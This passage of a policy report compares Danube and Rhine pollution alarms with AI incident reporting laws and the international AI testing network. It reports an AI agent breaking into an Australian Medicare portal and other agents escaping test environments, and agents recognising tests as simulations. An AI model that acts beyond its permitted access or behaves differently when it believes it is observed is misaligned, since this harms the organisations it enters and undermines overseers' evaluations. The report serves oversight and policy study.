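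- Fish catches and the variety of fish had declined across the basin.

The agency had an interest in presenting the project as a success, so these unflattering results are believable. But both dams were already operating when the pilot began, so the teams had to use older data for the "before" part of the comparison, which makes it harder to separate the effect of Xayaburi from that of the tributary dams. Laos, Thailand and Cambodia carried out the pilot monitoring without Vietnam, which is at the end of the river and depends on its sediment. All four members have since agreed to use the method in their regular monitoring and supported extending it to other dams on the main river. If the teams start before construction, they can collect a proper baseline.

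The largest gap in the Mekong commission's monitoring is upstream. The programme covers only the commission's four members, so outsiders follow China's dams largely by satellite, and Thailand has had to arrange joint sampling with Myanmar separately.

### AI incident registers built from the news

AI incidents have no equivalent of a border station. The two best-known public registers depend on other people to notice and describe an event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that searches news articles from around the world for harm involving AI and groups those about the same event. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project started in 2020, accepts reports from anyone. Its editors check each report and file it with others on the same incident. Most of these reports are also press articles.

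Both registers are useful for finding past cases and seeing what kinds of harm recur, but a government cannot use them to learn of an incident that nobody has made public. For three months after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the OECD's software had no article to find. The registers also overrepresent famous companies and countries with a large press, because journalists write more about them.

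The Rhine commission's warning about counts applies even more strongly to AI incidents. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions only because it searched its past runs. A company that never searches will have fewer recorded incidents and may look safer. If the number of recorded AI incidents doubles in a year, the cause could be more accidents, more searching, more press interest or some mixture, and no one can tell which from the registers alone.

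The closest match to two countries sampling a river at their shared border would be comparing the developer's log of what its agent did with the server logs of the organisation the agent entered. For that, the developer must tell the organisation promptly, which OpenAI did not do in the Medicare case.

### Three institutes test one model

Governments have made more progress in comparing their tests of AI models. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links public bodies that test advanced AI. China is not a member. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for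 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

The first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes closely resembled the Danube's laboratory comparison. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on school maths problems and a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. Both tests were too easy to reveal much about the model. The institutes mainly wanted to know whether they would get the same scores, and they got different ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

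| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, F1 score (accuracy measure, out of 100) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, no examples, with step-by-step reasoning |

The institutes' first results on the maths test differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and read the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on how long the model could reason and that their software extracted final answers differently. If the limit cuts the model off, or the software fails to extract the answer, a correct solution counts as wrong. After the correction, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. The problem was much like a Danube laboratory reporting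 in the wrong unit, because the measurement was sound and the mistake came afterwards. The British and American scores still differ by slightly more than their stated margins, but the gap between 95% and 96% is too small to matter for most purposes.

The reading test produced a different kind of disagreement. The American score was more than nine points above the British one, though neither institute had made a mistake. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions, and the model did better with them. Water chemists face a similar problem with lead, which can be dissolved in the water or attached to particles. A laboratory that measures only the dissolved part will report less than one that measures all of it. In 2023, the highest value in the Danube was 10.7 micrograms per litre for dissolved lead and 72.5 for total lead, which fewer stations measured. To avoid confusion, the Danube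 countries have agreed that everyone reports dissolved lead and that reporting total lead is optional.

AI institutes can agree on standard instructions in the same way, but if they all use the same simple ones, their scores will match and may all understate what the model can do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide to good practice, therefore sets different rules for scoring and instructions. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may adapt the instructions to each model when they want to know the most it can do, and they should document each change. Two institutes that follow this advice can still publish different scores, but others will be able to see why from the documented changes.

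### When nobody knows the right answer

Many questions about safety have no correct answer, unlike maths problems or the Danube tests, where the organisers know how much they added to a bottle. The network's third exercise showed how much this matters. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from eight countries and the EU tested AI agents in 2025. In one half of the exercise, they gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some of the tasks invited fraud or the leaking of private information. Two other AI models and people graded what the agents did.

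The first AI grader disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the second in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually too lenient. For example, if an agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders marked it as a failure, but an AI grader sometimes let it pass. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether the same run was harmful, and it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. An average of such judgements would show what most graders think, but there is no known correct value to check it against.

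In at least seven of the English runs, an agent's output showed signs that it had recognised the test as a simulation, a problem that water laboratories do not have. One agent invented a false identity as instructed, then added that such simulations should be used responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the institutes could all agree on a score that does not reflect its behaviour outside the test.

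### Who runs the tests

The Danube countries run their own laboratories, including poorer members such as Moldova. The AI network divides the work less evenly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages of the second exercise. Only Australia and Japan also ran their own, in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese. The other institutes mostly translated questions and judged the answers.

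*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published record of all three exercises. Every institute that led an exercise also ran the models, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The records may be incomplete, and Adan and colleagues note that Kenya and Canada may have preferred these roles. Even so, a government that has not run a test itself has to trust the lead institute's result, much like a downstream state without a laboratory, and would struggle to repeat the test when a company releases a new version of the model. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

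So far the network has compared methods in occasional exercises. It does not monitor models continuously, and its published exercises did not examine real incidents. The 2026 guide covers tests that software can grade, but not tests of agents or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after a meeting in Seoul that summer, announced that the members would work on agents next.

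## Deciding what must be reported and how soon

When a problem shows up at a sampling station or in a server log, someone must decide whether to tell the neighbouring countries. If every small leak must be reported, the recipients will stop paying attention. But if the upstream state can choose case by case, it has a motive to stay quiet. The Danube and Rhine countries have therefore agreed in advance on numerical thresholds for reporting. Laws on AI incidents set deadlines, some of them short, but most apply only after serious harm, and few require a report to the country where the harm occurred.

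### Amounts, hazard classes and river flow

The Danube's Accident Emergency Warning System links alert centres, the offices that send and receive each country's international river warnings. When staff learn of a spill, they must send a warning if its size exceeds an alert threshold, which depends on how dangerous the substance is and how much water the river is carrying. The countries rate the danger using the German water hazard classes, from 1 (slightly hazardous to water) to 3 (highly hazardous). The annex that lists the thresholds, *Alert thresholds for water pollution incidents*, adds a class 0 for the mildest substances and separate thresholds for some common mixtures.

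| Substance | Threshold at flows below 1,000 m³ per second (kg or litres) | Threshold at flows above 1,000 m³ per second (kg or litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Class 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Class 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Class 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Oil of unspecified type | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Water used to put out a fire | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Animal slurry and sewage | 10,000 | 100,000 |
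| Suspended ash | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each step up in hazard class lowers the threshold by a factor of ten, so a single formula covers all four classes. It converts a spill into the equivalent amount of a class 3 substance:

E = m × 10^(c − 3)

Here m is the amount in kilograms and c is the class, so 1,000 kg of a class 2 substance counts the same as 100 kg of a class 3 substance. The alert centre must send a warning if E is above 100 at low flow, or above 1,000 at high flow.

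Suppose a tank leaks 50,000 kg of a class 1 substance into the river within an hour, which makes E equal to 500. In a dry autumn, with a flow of 800 cubic metres a second, E is five times the limit and the alert centre must warn the countries downstream. In spring, with a flow of 2,000 cubic metres a second, the same leak is half the limit, and the table does not require a warning.

The difference is due to dilution. If the substance mixed evenly with the water passing during that hour, its concentration would be about 17 milligrams per litre in autumn and 7 in spring. The concentration falls by a factor of about two and a half, but the threshold rises tenfold. The threshold also jumps between 990 and 1,010 cubic metres a second, although the river hardly changes. But a duty officer can apply the table at night without a calculator, and two countries applying it to the same spill will get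 the same answer.

The exact amounts may have changed. The annex has no date, and it sorts substances by R-phrases, the chemical-label risk codes that the EU had replaced by 2015. The German edition of the alarm manual, ICPDR (2014), refers staff to a separate document for the thresholds. The later English edition, ICPDR's *International Operations Manual for PIACs of the Danube AEWS* (2019), still uses thresholds and the three hazard classes but does not list the amounts.

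### Why alert centres also report smaller spills

Under the 2019 manual, staff should send an alert whenever an accident could harm another country, even if the spill is below the threshold. The commission's expert group on accidents wanted to avoid "any suspicions of hiding facts". The group thought that an unnecessary alert does not exaggerate the pollution, and that it does much less harm than the loss of confidence when pollution crosses a border without a warning. Staff can also report harmless accidents as information if they are of major public interest. In the spring example, an alert centre just above a border should therefore probably send a warning anyway.

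This makes the table a minimum. An upstream state cannot argue that a spill above the threshold was too small to mention, and the commission has told states to err on the side of reporting when they judge smaller spills. The manual sets no deadline in hours for the first message but tells staff to send it as soon as possible. To save time, they need to fill in only the most important fields and can add the rest later.

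It is hard to tell whether alert centres follow this advice. According to ICPDR's *AEWS* page, pollution risks, mostly oil spills, have triggered the system only 21 times since 2014. The Rhine's alert centres reported almost as many events in 2025 alone, though the river's basin is much smaller. The Danube may have had fewer accidents, or its countries may still not report small ones. But the figures are not quite comparable, because the Rhine plan has a separate type of message for lesser events.

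ICPR's *International Warning- and Alarm Plan Rhine* covers sudden pollution whose amount or concentration may harm the river. In practice the stations often compare concentrations in the water with guide values, which can catch far smaller spills than the Danube's limits on amounts. In September 2025 a breakdown at Ludwigshafen released 331 kg of caprolactam, a hazard class 1 substance used to make nylon. The alert centre in Koblenz reported the spill, although it was only about a thirtieth of the lowest Danube threshold for that class. The centre calculated a peak of 6.7 micrograms per litre, more than twice the guide value of 3, and expected the concentration to fall below that value within about 15 kilometres. It did not expect any harm to river life.

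ICPR also records messages about events that did not meet the formal conditions:

- In September, naphthalene at the German-Dutch border did not meet the plan's 24-hour conditions, but some concentrations were well above the guide values. The Düsseldorf centre sent the message anyway.
- In December, a single sample contained 3.9 micrograms per litre of cyclohexanone, an industrial solvent. The centre stated that this did not exceed the reporting threshold, and informed the others because stations further down had also found the solvent.
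- In June, after a fire on an industrial estate near Kottenheim, contaminated firefighting water ran into a tributary. The Koblenz centre issued a full warning before anything had reached the Rhine. Barriers held most of the water back, and five days later the centre lifted part of the warning.

Only two of the 20 events in 2025 led to a warning, the message for serious pollution. The other 18 led to information messages. These let a centre tell its neighbours about a problem without claiming that it is dangerous, so the centre has less reason to wait until it is sure.

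### The salt that triggered no alarm

High chloride levels from salt repeatedly closed the Dutch drinking water intake at Andijk without setting off the Rhine alarm. The intake closed seven times in 2025 for a total of 13 days, down from 86 days in 2022 and 70 in 2023.

The plan deals with sudden pollution, and the salt had no sudden source, so no alert centre had failed to do its job. The Rhine states have dealt with the part of the salt that came down the river through long negotiations over discharges, since an alarm would not help much with pollution that arrives every day.

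In 2025 the intake on the Haringvliet, further south, also closed seven times, for almost six days in total, because high flows had made the water cloudy. The Dutch government and the drinking water companies have agreed on additional national alert values for the water at the German border. Seven measurements exceeded these values in 2025, including cloudiness and benzene but not chloride.

A threshold for single events will miss harm that builds up from many small contributions, however low the threshold is. An AI reporting rule with such a threshold would miss a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice in Khmer, because no single conversation would be serious enough to report.

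### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", and requires reports "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines, in days, for Article 55 reports from the companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

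In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with a very large amount of computing power. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, passed in 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. China, India and Australia mainly rely on general cybersecurity rules, which they wrote with hackers in mind. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025.

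| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must the affected state be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred; for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Inside the EU, usually |
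| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Not expressly |
| EU code of practice | The same, with separate deadlines by type of harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As under Article 55 | Not expressly |
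| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | New York State | No |
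| China, 2025 cybersecurity incident rules | An incident above a set size, for example a leak of over a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Chinese authorities | Only China |
| India, 2022 directions | A listed type of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems | 6 hours | CERT-In | Only India |
| Australia, critical infrastructure law | A cyber incident that affects critical infrastructure | 12 hours if the impact is significant; otherwise 72 hours | Australian Signals Directorate | Only Australia |
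| OECD framework | None; it is a voluntary template | None | None | No |

The OECD framework lists 29 items that a report can cover, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who uses the template. If many countries adopted it, they could compare incidents more easily. But it only standardises the content of a report, and whether anyone has to write one depends on national law.

### Rules that do not yet apply

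Article 73 is formally in force, but it has almost nothing to apply to until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. *AI Act Documents*, an online edition of the law, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

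Systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their makers later change the design significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore sell an unchanged high-risk system to private customers for years without having to report its incidents.

The European Commission was also late with its guidance on the reporting duty. It was due by 2 August 2025, but the first draft came out on 26 September, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

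The postponement did not affect Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. Article 55 is also the more relevant article for the accidents of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic develop general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

### Counting harm instead of what escaped

The Danube thresholds are based on how much went into the river, which a plant manager can often estimate within minutes. Most AI laws instead base reporting on consequences, such as a death, an injury or a breakdown of critical infrastructure. It can take weeks to establish whether an intrusion had such consequences, and until then a company can believe in good faith that it has nothing to report.

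California's SB 53 shows how high this threshold can be. Under the law, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests meant to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so it would probably not have qualified.

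The EU code of practice is closer to the river commissions' approach because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A duty to report whenever an AI agent enters an outside system without permission, whatever the damage, would be even closer. The developer would know from its own logs whether this had happened, without waiting for the victim to assess the harm.

A duty to report every unauthorised access in full could produce so many reports that serious cases are missed. OpenAI searched billions of past runs, and agents probably do many things that technically lack permission but do not matter, like opening a page that its owner forgot to protect. The Rhine's solution would be to send a short notice for any unauthorised access and a warning for cases that could do harm. None of the AI rules in the table makes this distinction.

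Article 73 does address another common reason for delay, missing information. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a company may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The Danube manual also allows this. Under such a rule, OpenAI could hardly have defended waiting for a full account.

The deadlines would have made some difference. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. Counted from then, a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day deadline by 27 August, two weeks before the email to Services Australia. But all these periods begin when the company becomes aware of an incident or determines that one has occurred.

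### Who tells the affected state

Article 73 is the only rule in the table that requires a company to report to the country where the harm occurred, even if the company is based in another. If a French company's high-risk system injures someone in Poland, the company must report to the Polish authority. If the location is unclear, the Commission's draft guidance uses the place of business of the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), as Freshfields explains. The two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" covers, among other things, breaches of EU law that harm people in at least two member states other than the one where the breach began.

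The Digital Omnibus introduced an exception for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. They now report to the AI Office instead of the affected member state. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority of the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. If an American developer has its EU representative in Ireland and its system causes serious harm in Romania, the amendment expressly requires the AI Office to inform Ireland, the equivalent of the upstream country on a river. It doesn't expressly require the AI Office to inform Romania.

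Romania may still learn of the case, either because the AI Office chooses to tell it or through the EU's general procedures for dangerous products. If the AI Office plans to restrict the system on the Romanian market, it must notify the Romanian authority first. Romania can also ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office then has up to four months to say whether it will. Romania can make that request only if it already knows enough to give well-founded reasons for suspecting a breach.

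The change had a practical reason. A single office in Brussels can build expertise on a few large developers, and a company with users in 27 countries does not have to deal with 27 authorities. But these advantages would remain if the AI Office also had to forward each report to the state where the harm occurred.

Outside the EU, an affected state has no right to a report under any of these laws unless its own law creates that right. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under certain agreements, but does not require it to. California's emergency office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

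None of the AI laws in the table would have obliged OpenAI, California or the European Commission to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion. Australia's reporting law for critical infrastructure applies to the system's operator, not to a foreign company whose agent breaks in. Nobody was hurt, so California's law probably did not apply. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Commission within five days, even though the victim was in Australia.

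A state can try to solve this by extending its own law to foreign companies. CERT-In, India's response team, says its six-hour rule covers companies abroad that serve Indian users. The amended EU Act similarly applies to providers in other countries that place models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Large markets can do this fairly easily because companies want to keep selling there, but a small country has less leverage. And if every country followed India's example, a company whose agent had entered systems in twenty countries might have to meet twenty deadlines, some within hours, before it understood what had happened.

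The river commissions avoid this by making governments responsible for warning each other. A factory on the Danube reports to its own country's authorities, and the national alert centre warns the countries downstream through one shared system. The AI laws also require companies to report to a regulator, but outside the EU they don't provide for governments to warn each other.

### The European Commission's inquiries

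The EU is now testing how far its powers reach. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot escape), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models.

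*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing a Bloomberg article, that the Commission also wanted to know whether the summer's breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. The Commission, which has the power to fine the companies, was still asking this three months after they disclosed the breaches.

Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. In early December a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

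The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market. The breaches happened during tests, so lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act does not cover them. The exemption makes sense because a university or start-up should not need to satisfy a regulator before it has a product.

The Commission has counterarguments. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could also argue that an agent that breaks into another company's servers falls under "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption excludes. But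 the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

Whether the companies can invoke the exemption for work before a model reaches the market may depend on which model was involved. This is harder if the company was already selling the model. The company has a stronger case if the model was unreleased, although it may already have duties as the provider of earlier models. A ruling for the companies would also limit the duty to report, so a developer whose agent broke into an EU hospital during a test might not have to tell the AI Office under the Act.

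## Sending the alarm and confirming that it arrived

A duty to report does little good if nobody reads the report. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for the public, and no rule required Services Australia to confirm that it had arrived. The Danube and Rhine countries have agreed in advance which office in each country receives warnings and which neighbours each warning must go to. On the Danube, a sender who gets no confirmation within three hours must resend the message.

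### Who answers on the Danube

Each Danube country organises its national warning system as it likes, but cross-border messages go through its alert centre. The ICPDR manual lists 14 centres in 13 countries. Ukraine has two, in Uzhhorod and Izmail, because its share of the basin is in separate pieces. The manual lists none for Montenegro, where only a few mountain tributaries rise.

Every alert centre has three units, which can be in different buildings or belong to different organisations:

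- The communication unit sends and receives messages 24 hours a day.
- The expert unit judges whether the pollution could do harm in another country. It can look up substances in a database that Germany's environment agency maintains.
- The decision unit decides when to send an international warning and which authorities at home need to act.

The person on duty at night therefore only needs to know how to reach a chemist and someone with the authority to tell a neighbouring state that a local factory has poisoned its river. The drawback is that a warning may have to wait until both answer the phone.

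### A spill from the first message to the end of the alert

Suppose a tank bursts late on a Saturday evening at an Austrian chemical plant on the Danube, not far above Bratislava. Under the manual, the alarm would run as follows:

1. The Austrian authorities tell the alert centre in Vienna. Its experts conclude that the chemical could reach Slovakia, and the decision unit agrees to send a warning.
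2. The duty officer opens an incident report on the system's website and gives the incident a name, which will appear in the subject line of every later message. All centres use the same form. For the first message the officer fills in only the priority fields.
3. The website selects the recipients from a fixed routing table. Warnings about the Danube go from Austria to Slovakia and Hungary, and every message also goes to the commission's secretariat. Nobody in Vienna has to decide that night whom to tell.
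4. The centres in Bratislava and Budapest receive an email or text message, and their staff open the report in their own language. The software translates standard phrases and choices from lists. It cannot translate free text, so officers write that in English.
5. Both centres confirm receipt. If Vienna has no confirmation after three hours, it must send the message again. The same rule applies to every update.
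6. Vienna updates the report when it learns more about the chemical or the accident, until all the fields are complete if possible.
7. Once the pollution has left Austria, Vienna ends its own part of the alert and the centre in Bratislava takes over. It decides whether countries further down are still at risk, and if so it issues its own warning for the same incident.
8. When no further harm across a border is likely, the active centre ends the alert and tells everyone involved. After a major incident, the centres write a summary that must include a critical evaluation of how the procedure worked.

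Requiring confirmation makes the sender responsible for checking that the warning arrived. Without it, Vienna could truthfully claim to have warned Slovakia even if a broken fax machine had stopped the message from getting through. But a confirmation proves only that someone opened the message, not that anyone understood it or closed a water intake. The manual also sets no further step if the second message goes unanswered, although staff are free to telephone.

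The handover works because the next country usually has the most recent measurements. It also means that a delay at one centre can hold up the warning for everyone downstream. Under the manual, staff reduce this risk by also informing the second country downstream if the river crosses the first one quickly.

Staff can use the form to report events its designers did not plan for. It has no category for radioactive water, so the manual tells staff to choose "Others" and describe the problem. Australian officials had no such option in September 2026, when they lost time over whether an intrusion by a company's own AI agent was a new kind of incident.

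### Rumours and rehearsals

A Slovak official who hears on the radio about a spill in Austria can send Vienna an informal message. It reaches the same duty staff as an alert would, at any hour, but it is clearly labelled as not being one, and the system does not record it as an accident. The official can therefore ask about the spill without accusing anyone. The formal request for information is only for pollution that someone has found in the water.

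The secretariat tests the system every six months. It invents a scenario and sends it up or down the river through the normal channels, with every message marked "Test". Each centre must confirm within three hours, and its communication unit must also contact the experts and decision-makers on duty. The tests should therefore reveal an outdated phone number within about six months.

The tests matter because real alarms are rare. The ICPDR counted two warnings between November 2024 and October 2025. One followed an oil spill near Ruse in Bulgaria in January, and the other concerned discoloured water in the Begej Canal in August. There are 14 centres, so most duty officers probably went the whole year without issuing a warning.

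The test in April 2025 showed that the technology worked but that communication systems and preparedness could improve. In October, experts from the member countries met in Bratislava and ran a larger exercise with all 14 centres, simulating pollution moving down several rivers. During the exercise, they found and fixed a software fault that affected follow-up reports. The commission's summary does not name the centres that had problems in April. This spares members embarrassment and may make them more willing to take part, but it also means the public cannot tell whether a particular centre was slow.

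### Seven centres and three kinds of message on the Rhine

The Rhine plan has seven alert centres, in Basel, Strasbourg, Göppingen, Wiesbaden, Koblenz, Düsseldorf and Lelystad. Four of them are in Germany because the German states, not the federal government, manage most water matters. The centres can send three kinds of message:

- A warning reports serious pollution by substances that could harm the river.
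- An information message covers lesser events, such as a concentration above a guide value. It also alerts waterworks as a precaution and gives the other centres reliable facts when an accident is in the news.
- A search notice asks for help in finding an unknown source, so it goes to upstream countries as well.

Of the 20 events on the Rhine in 2025, two led to warnings and 18 to information messages. The Danube also had two warnings over roughly the same period. Four of the Rhine events also led to search notices, according to the ICPR. Thirteen of the 20 events involved chemicals, four involved oil or diesel, and one involved firefighting water. The centres did not know what the substance was in the other two.

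A centre can also change the level of a message. On 9 June 2025, the Düsseldorf centre sent an information message about naphthalene at the Dutch border. A day later, after seeing the peak values from individual samples, it raised the message to a warning.

Less urgent messages can still take days to send and answer. Düsseldorf sent one about a trace of herbicide on Friday, 10 January 2025, three days after the measurement. The centre in Göppingen replied the same day, but the replies from Basel, Strasbourg and Koblenz are dated the following Monday. The delay over the weekend did no harm because nobody was in danger.

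All 20 events came from Koblenz and Düsseldorf. Those two centres cover large chemical plants and busy measuring stations, but Basel has a chemical industry too. The figures don't show whether the upper Rhine had no such events that year or its centres are slower to report minor ones. The count leaves out Lelystad, at the end of the river, which reports its own measurements separately.

The Dutch also use different software from the other Rhine countries. Their system receives international messages through a link to the other countries' system and passes alarms on to water companies, water boards and regional offices. A country can therefore join a shared alarm and keep the system its own waterworks already use. If the Rhine's main system fails, the centres send messages by email, or by smartphone if email fails too.

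### Flood and drought forecasts on the Mekong

The Mekong commission's most developed warnings are about the amount of water in the river. Its flood and drought centre in Phnom Penh collects rainfall and water levels from stations in the member countries and forecasts the river's height at points along its course for the next few days. It publishes these forecasts daily in the wet season and weekly in the dry season, and also issues drought forecasts. National agencies then decide whether to warn the public or move people.

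Governments share flood information fairly easily, since nobody is to blame for heavy rain. Sharing becomes harder when the water comes from a dam, because forecasters need the operator to tell them about a release before it happens. For chemical spills, the Mekong commission's members rely mainly on the loosely worded duty to notify in their agreement. They have no public record of alarms like those on the Rhine and the Danube.

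### The Sandoz fire of 1986

Shortly after midnight on 1 November 1986, a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz caught fire at Schweizerhalle, just upstream of Basel. It held well over 1,000 tonnes of chemicals, mostly pesticides. Firefighters used thousands of cubic metres of water, and much of it ran into the Rhine, carrying many tonnes of pesticides and a dye that turned the river red. The poison killed eels along about 400 kilometres of the river.

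Officials in Basel focused first on the smoke. They woke the city with sirens before dawn and told people to stay indoors. The Rhine states already had an international alarm service, but the warning went out hours late, and governments downstream complained that they could not get a clear account of what was in the water. The delay mattered most to towns just downstream of Basel. The Dutch border was some 700 kilometres away, so the Dutch had more than a week to prepare to close their water intakes before the pollution arrived.

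The accident led to large reforms in both prevention and the alarm. The states revised the warning plan so that a network of main centres would send standard messages. Scientists developed a computer model that predicts when a wave of pollution will reach a given place and how strong it will be, and they calibrated it by releasing harmless dye into the river and measuring how the dye travelled. A warning can now include an arrival time, which a waterworks needs in order to decide when to close its intake and how long its reserves must last.

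The caprolactam spill at Ludwigshafen in September 2025 shows how precise such calculations can be. The Koblenz centre expected the peak at kilometre 436 of the Rhine at 5 a.m. and the concentration to fall below the guide value at kilometre 451 at 8.50 a.m., which implies a speed of about 3.9 kilometres an hour. If the Danube flowed at the same speed, pollution would travel about 12 kilometres during the three hours that the Danube rules allow for confirmation. That delay is acceptable for a city a day downstream but long for a waterworks just across the border.

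The Danube countries do not have one spill model for the whole basin. In 2025 their accident experts compared the models for the Elbe, the Rhine and the Sava, but found that applying one model to such a varied basin would be complicated. They want to find out what users would need before they develop one.

### The Baia Mare spill of 2000

The Danube alarm was less than three years old when it faced its first major accident. Late on 30 January 2000, a waste-pond dam gave way at a gold-processing plant near Baia Mare, in north-western Romania. About 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide and heavy metals ran into small rivers that feed the Someș, which joins the Tisza in Hungary. The Tisza joins the Danube in Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia.

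Romania warned Hungary on 31 January, and the cyanide crossed the border on 1 February. Hungarian officials used the time to suspend the use of river water for drinking and to operate the dam at Kisköre so that the poison would stay out of most of the reservoir behind it. A warning can protect people and waterworks because they can stop using the water, but the fish in the river could not escape the cyanide, and more than 1,000 tonnes of them died in the Hungarian part.

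The ICPDR regards the accident and a second spill of mine waste, at Baia Borșa that March, as a successful test of its alarm system, and credits the system with preventing worse damage along the Tisza. This is the commission's assessment of its own system, but a United Nations team that investigated the first spill also concluded that timely exchange of information among Romania, Hungary and Yugoslavia had reduced the damage.

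Yugoslavia, the next country down the Tisza, did not yet take part in the alarm network, so its officials had to learn of the cyanide by other means. Serbia and Bosnia and Herzegovina joined in 2005.

In 2003 and 2004 the countries replaced satellite communication with a website that alerts staff by text message. The commission says the reasons were effectiveness and cost, and does not link the change to Baia Mare. About ten years later, the countries upgraded the system again. Before the upgrade, staff had to piece together what had happened from many separate messages. Now each incident has one page, where centres add updates, comments, photographs and maps. If the pollution crosses a second country and threatens a third, each country's report appears on that page, and the incident stays open until all the reports are complete.

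### The Medicare intrusion under the Danube rules

The Danube procedure can show which delays in the Australian case were avoidable. Suppose the United States and Australia each had an alert centre in 2026, and American law required OpenAI to report to the American centre, as a factory reports a spill to its own country's authorities. The table compares what happened with what the rules would have required. Dates are in Australian time.

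| Date | What happened | Under the Danube rules |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | OpenAI's agent enters the portal | The same; nobody knows, so nobody can send a warning |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion | OpenAI tells the American centre, which sends a short first warning; the Australian centre confirms within three hours or the Americans send it again |
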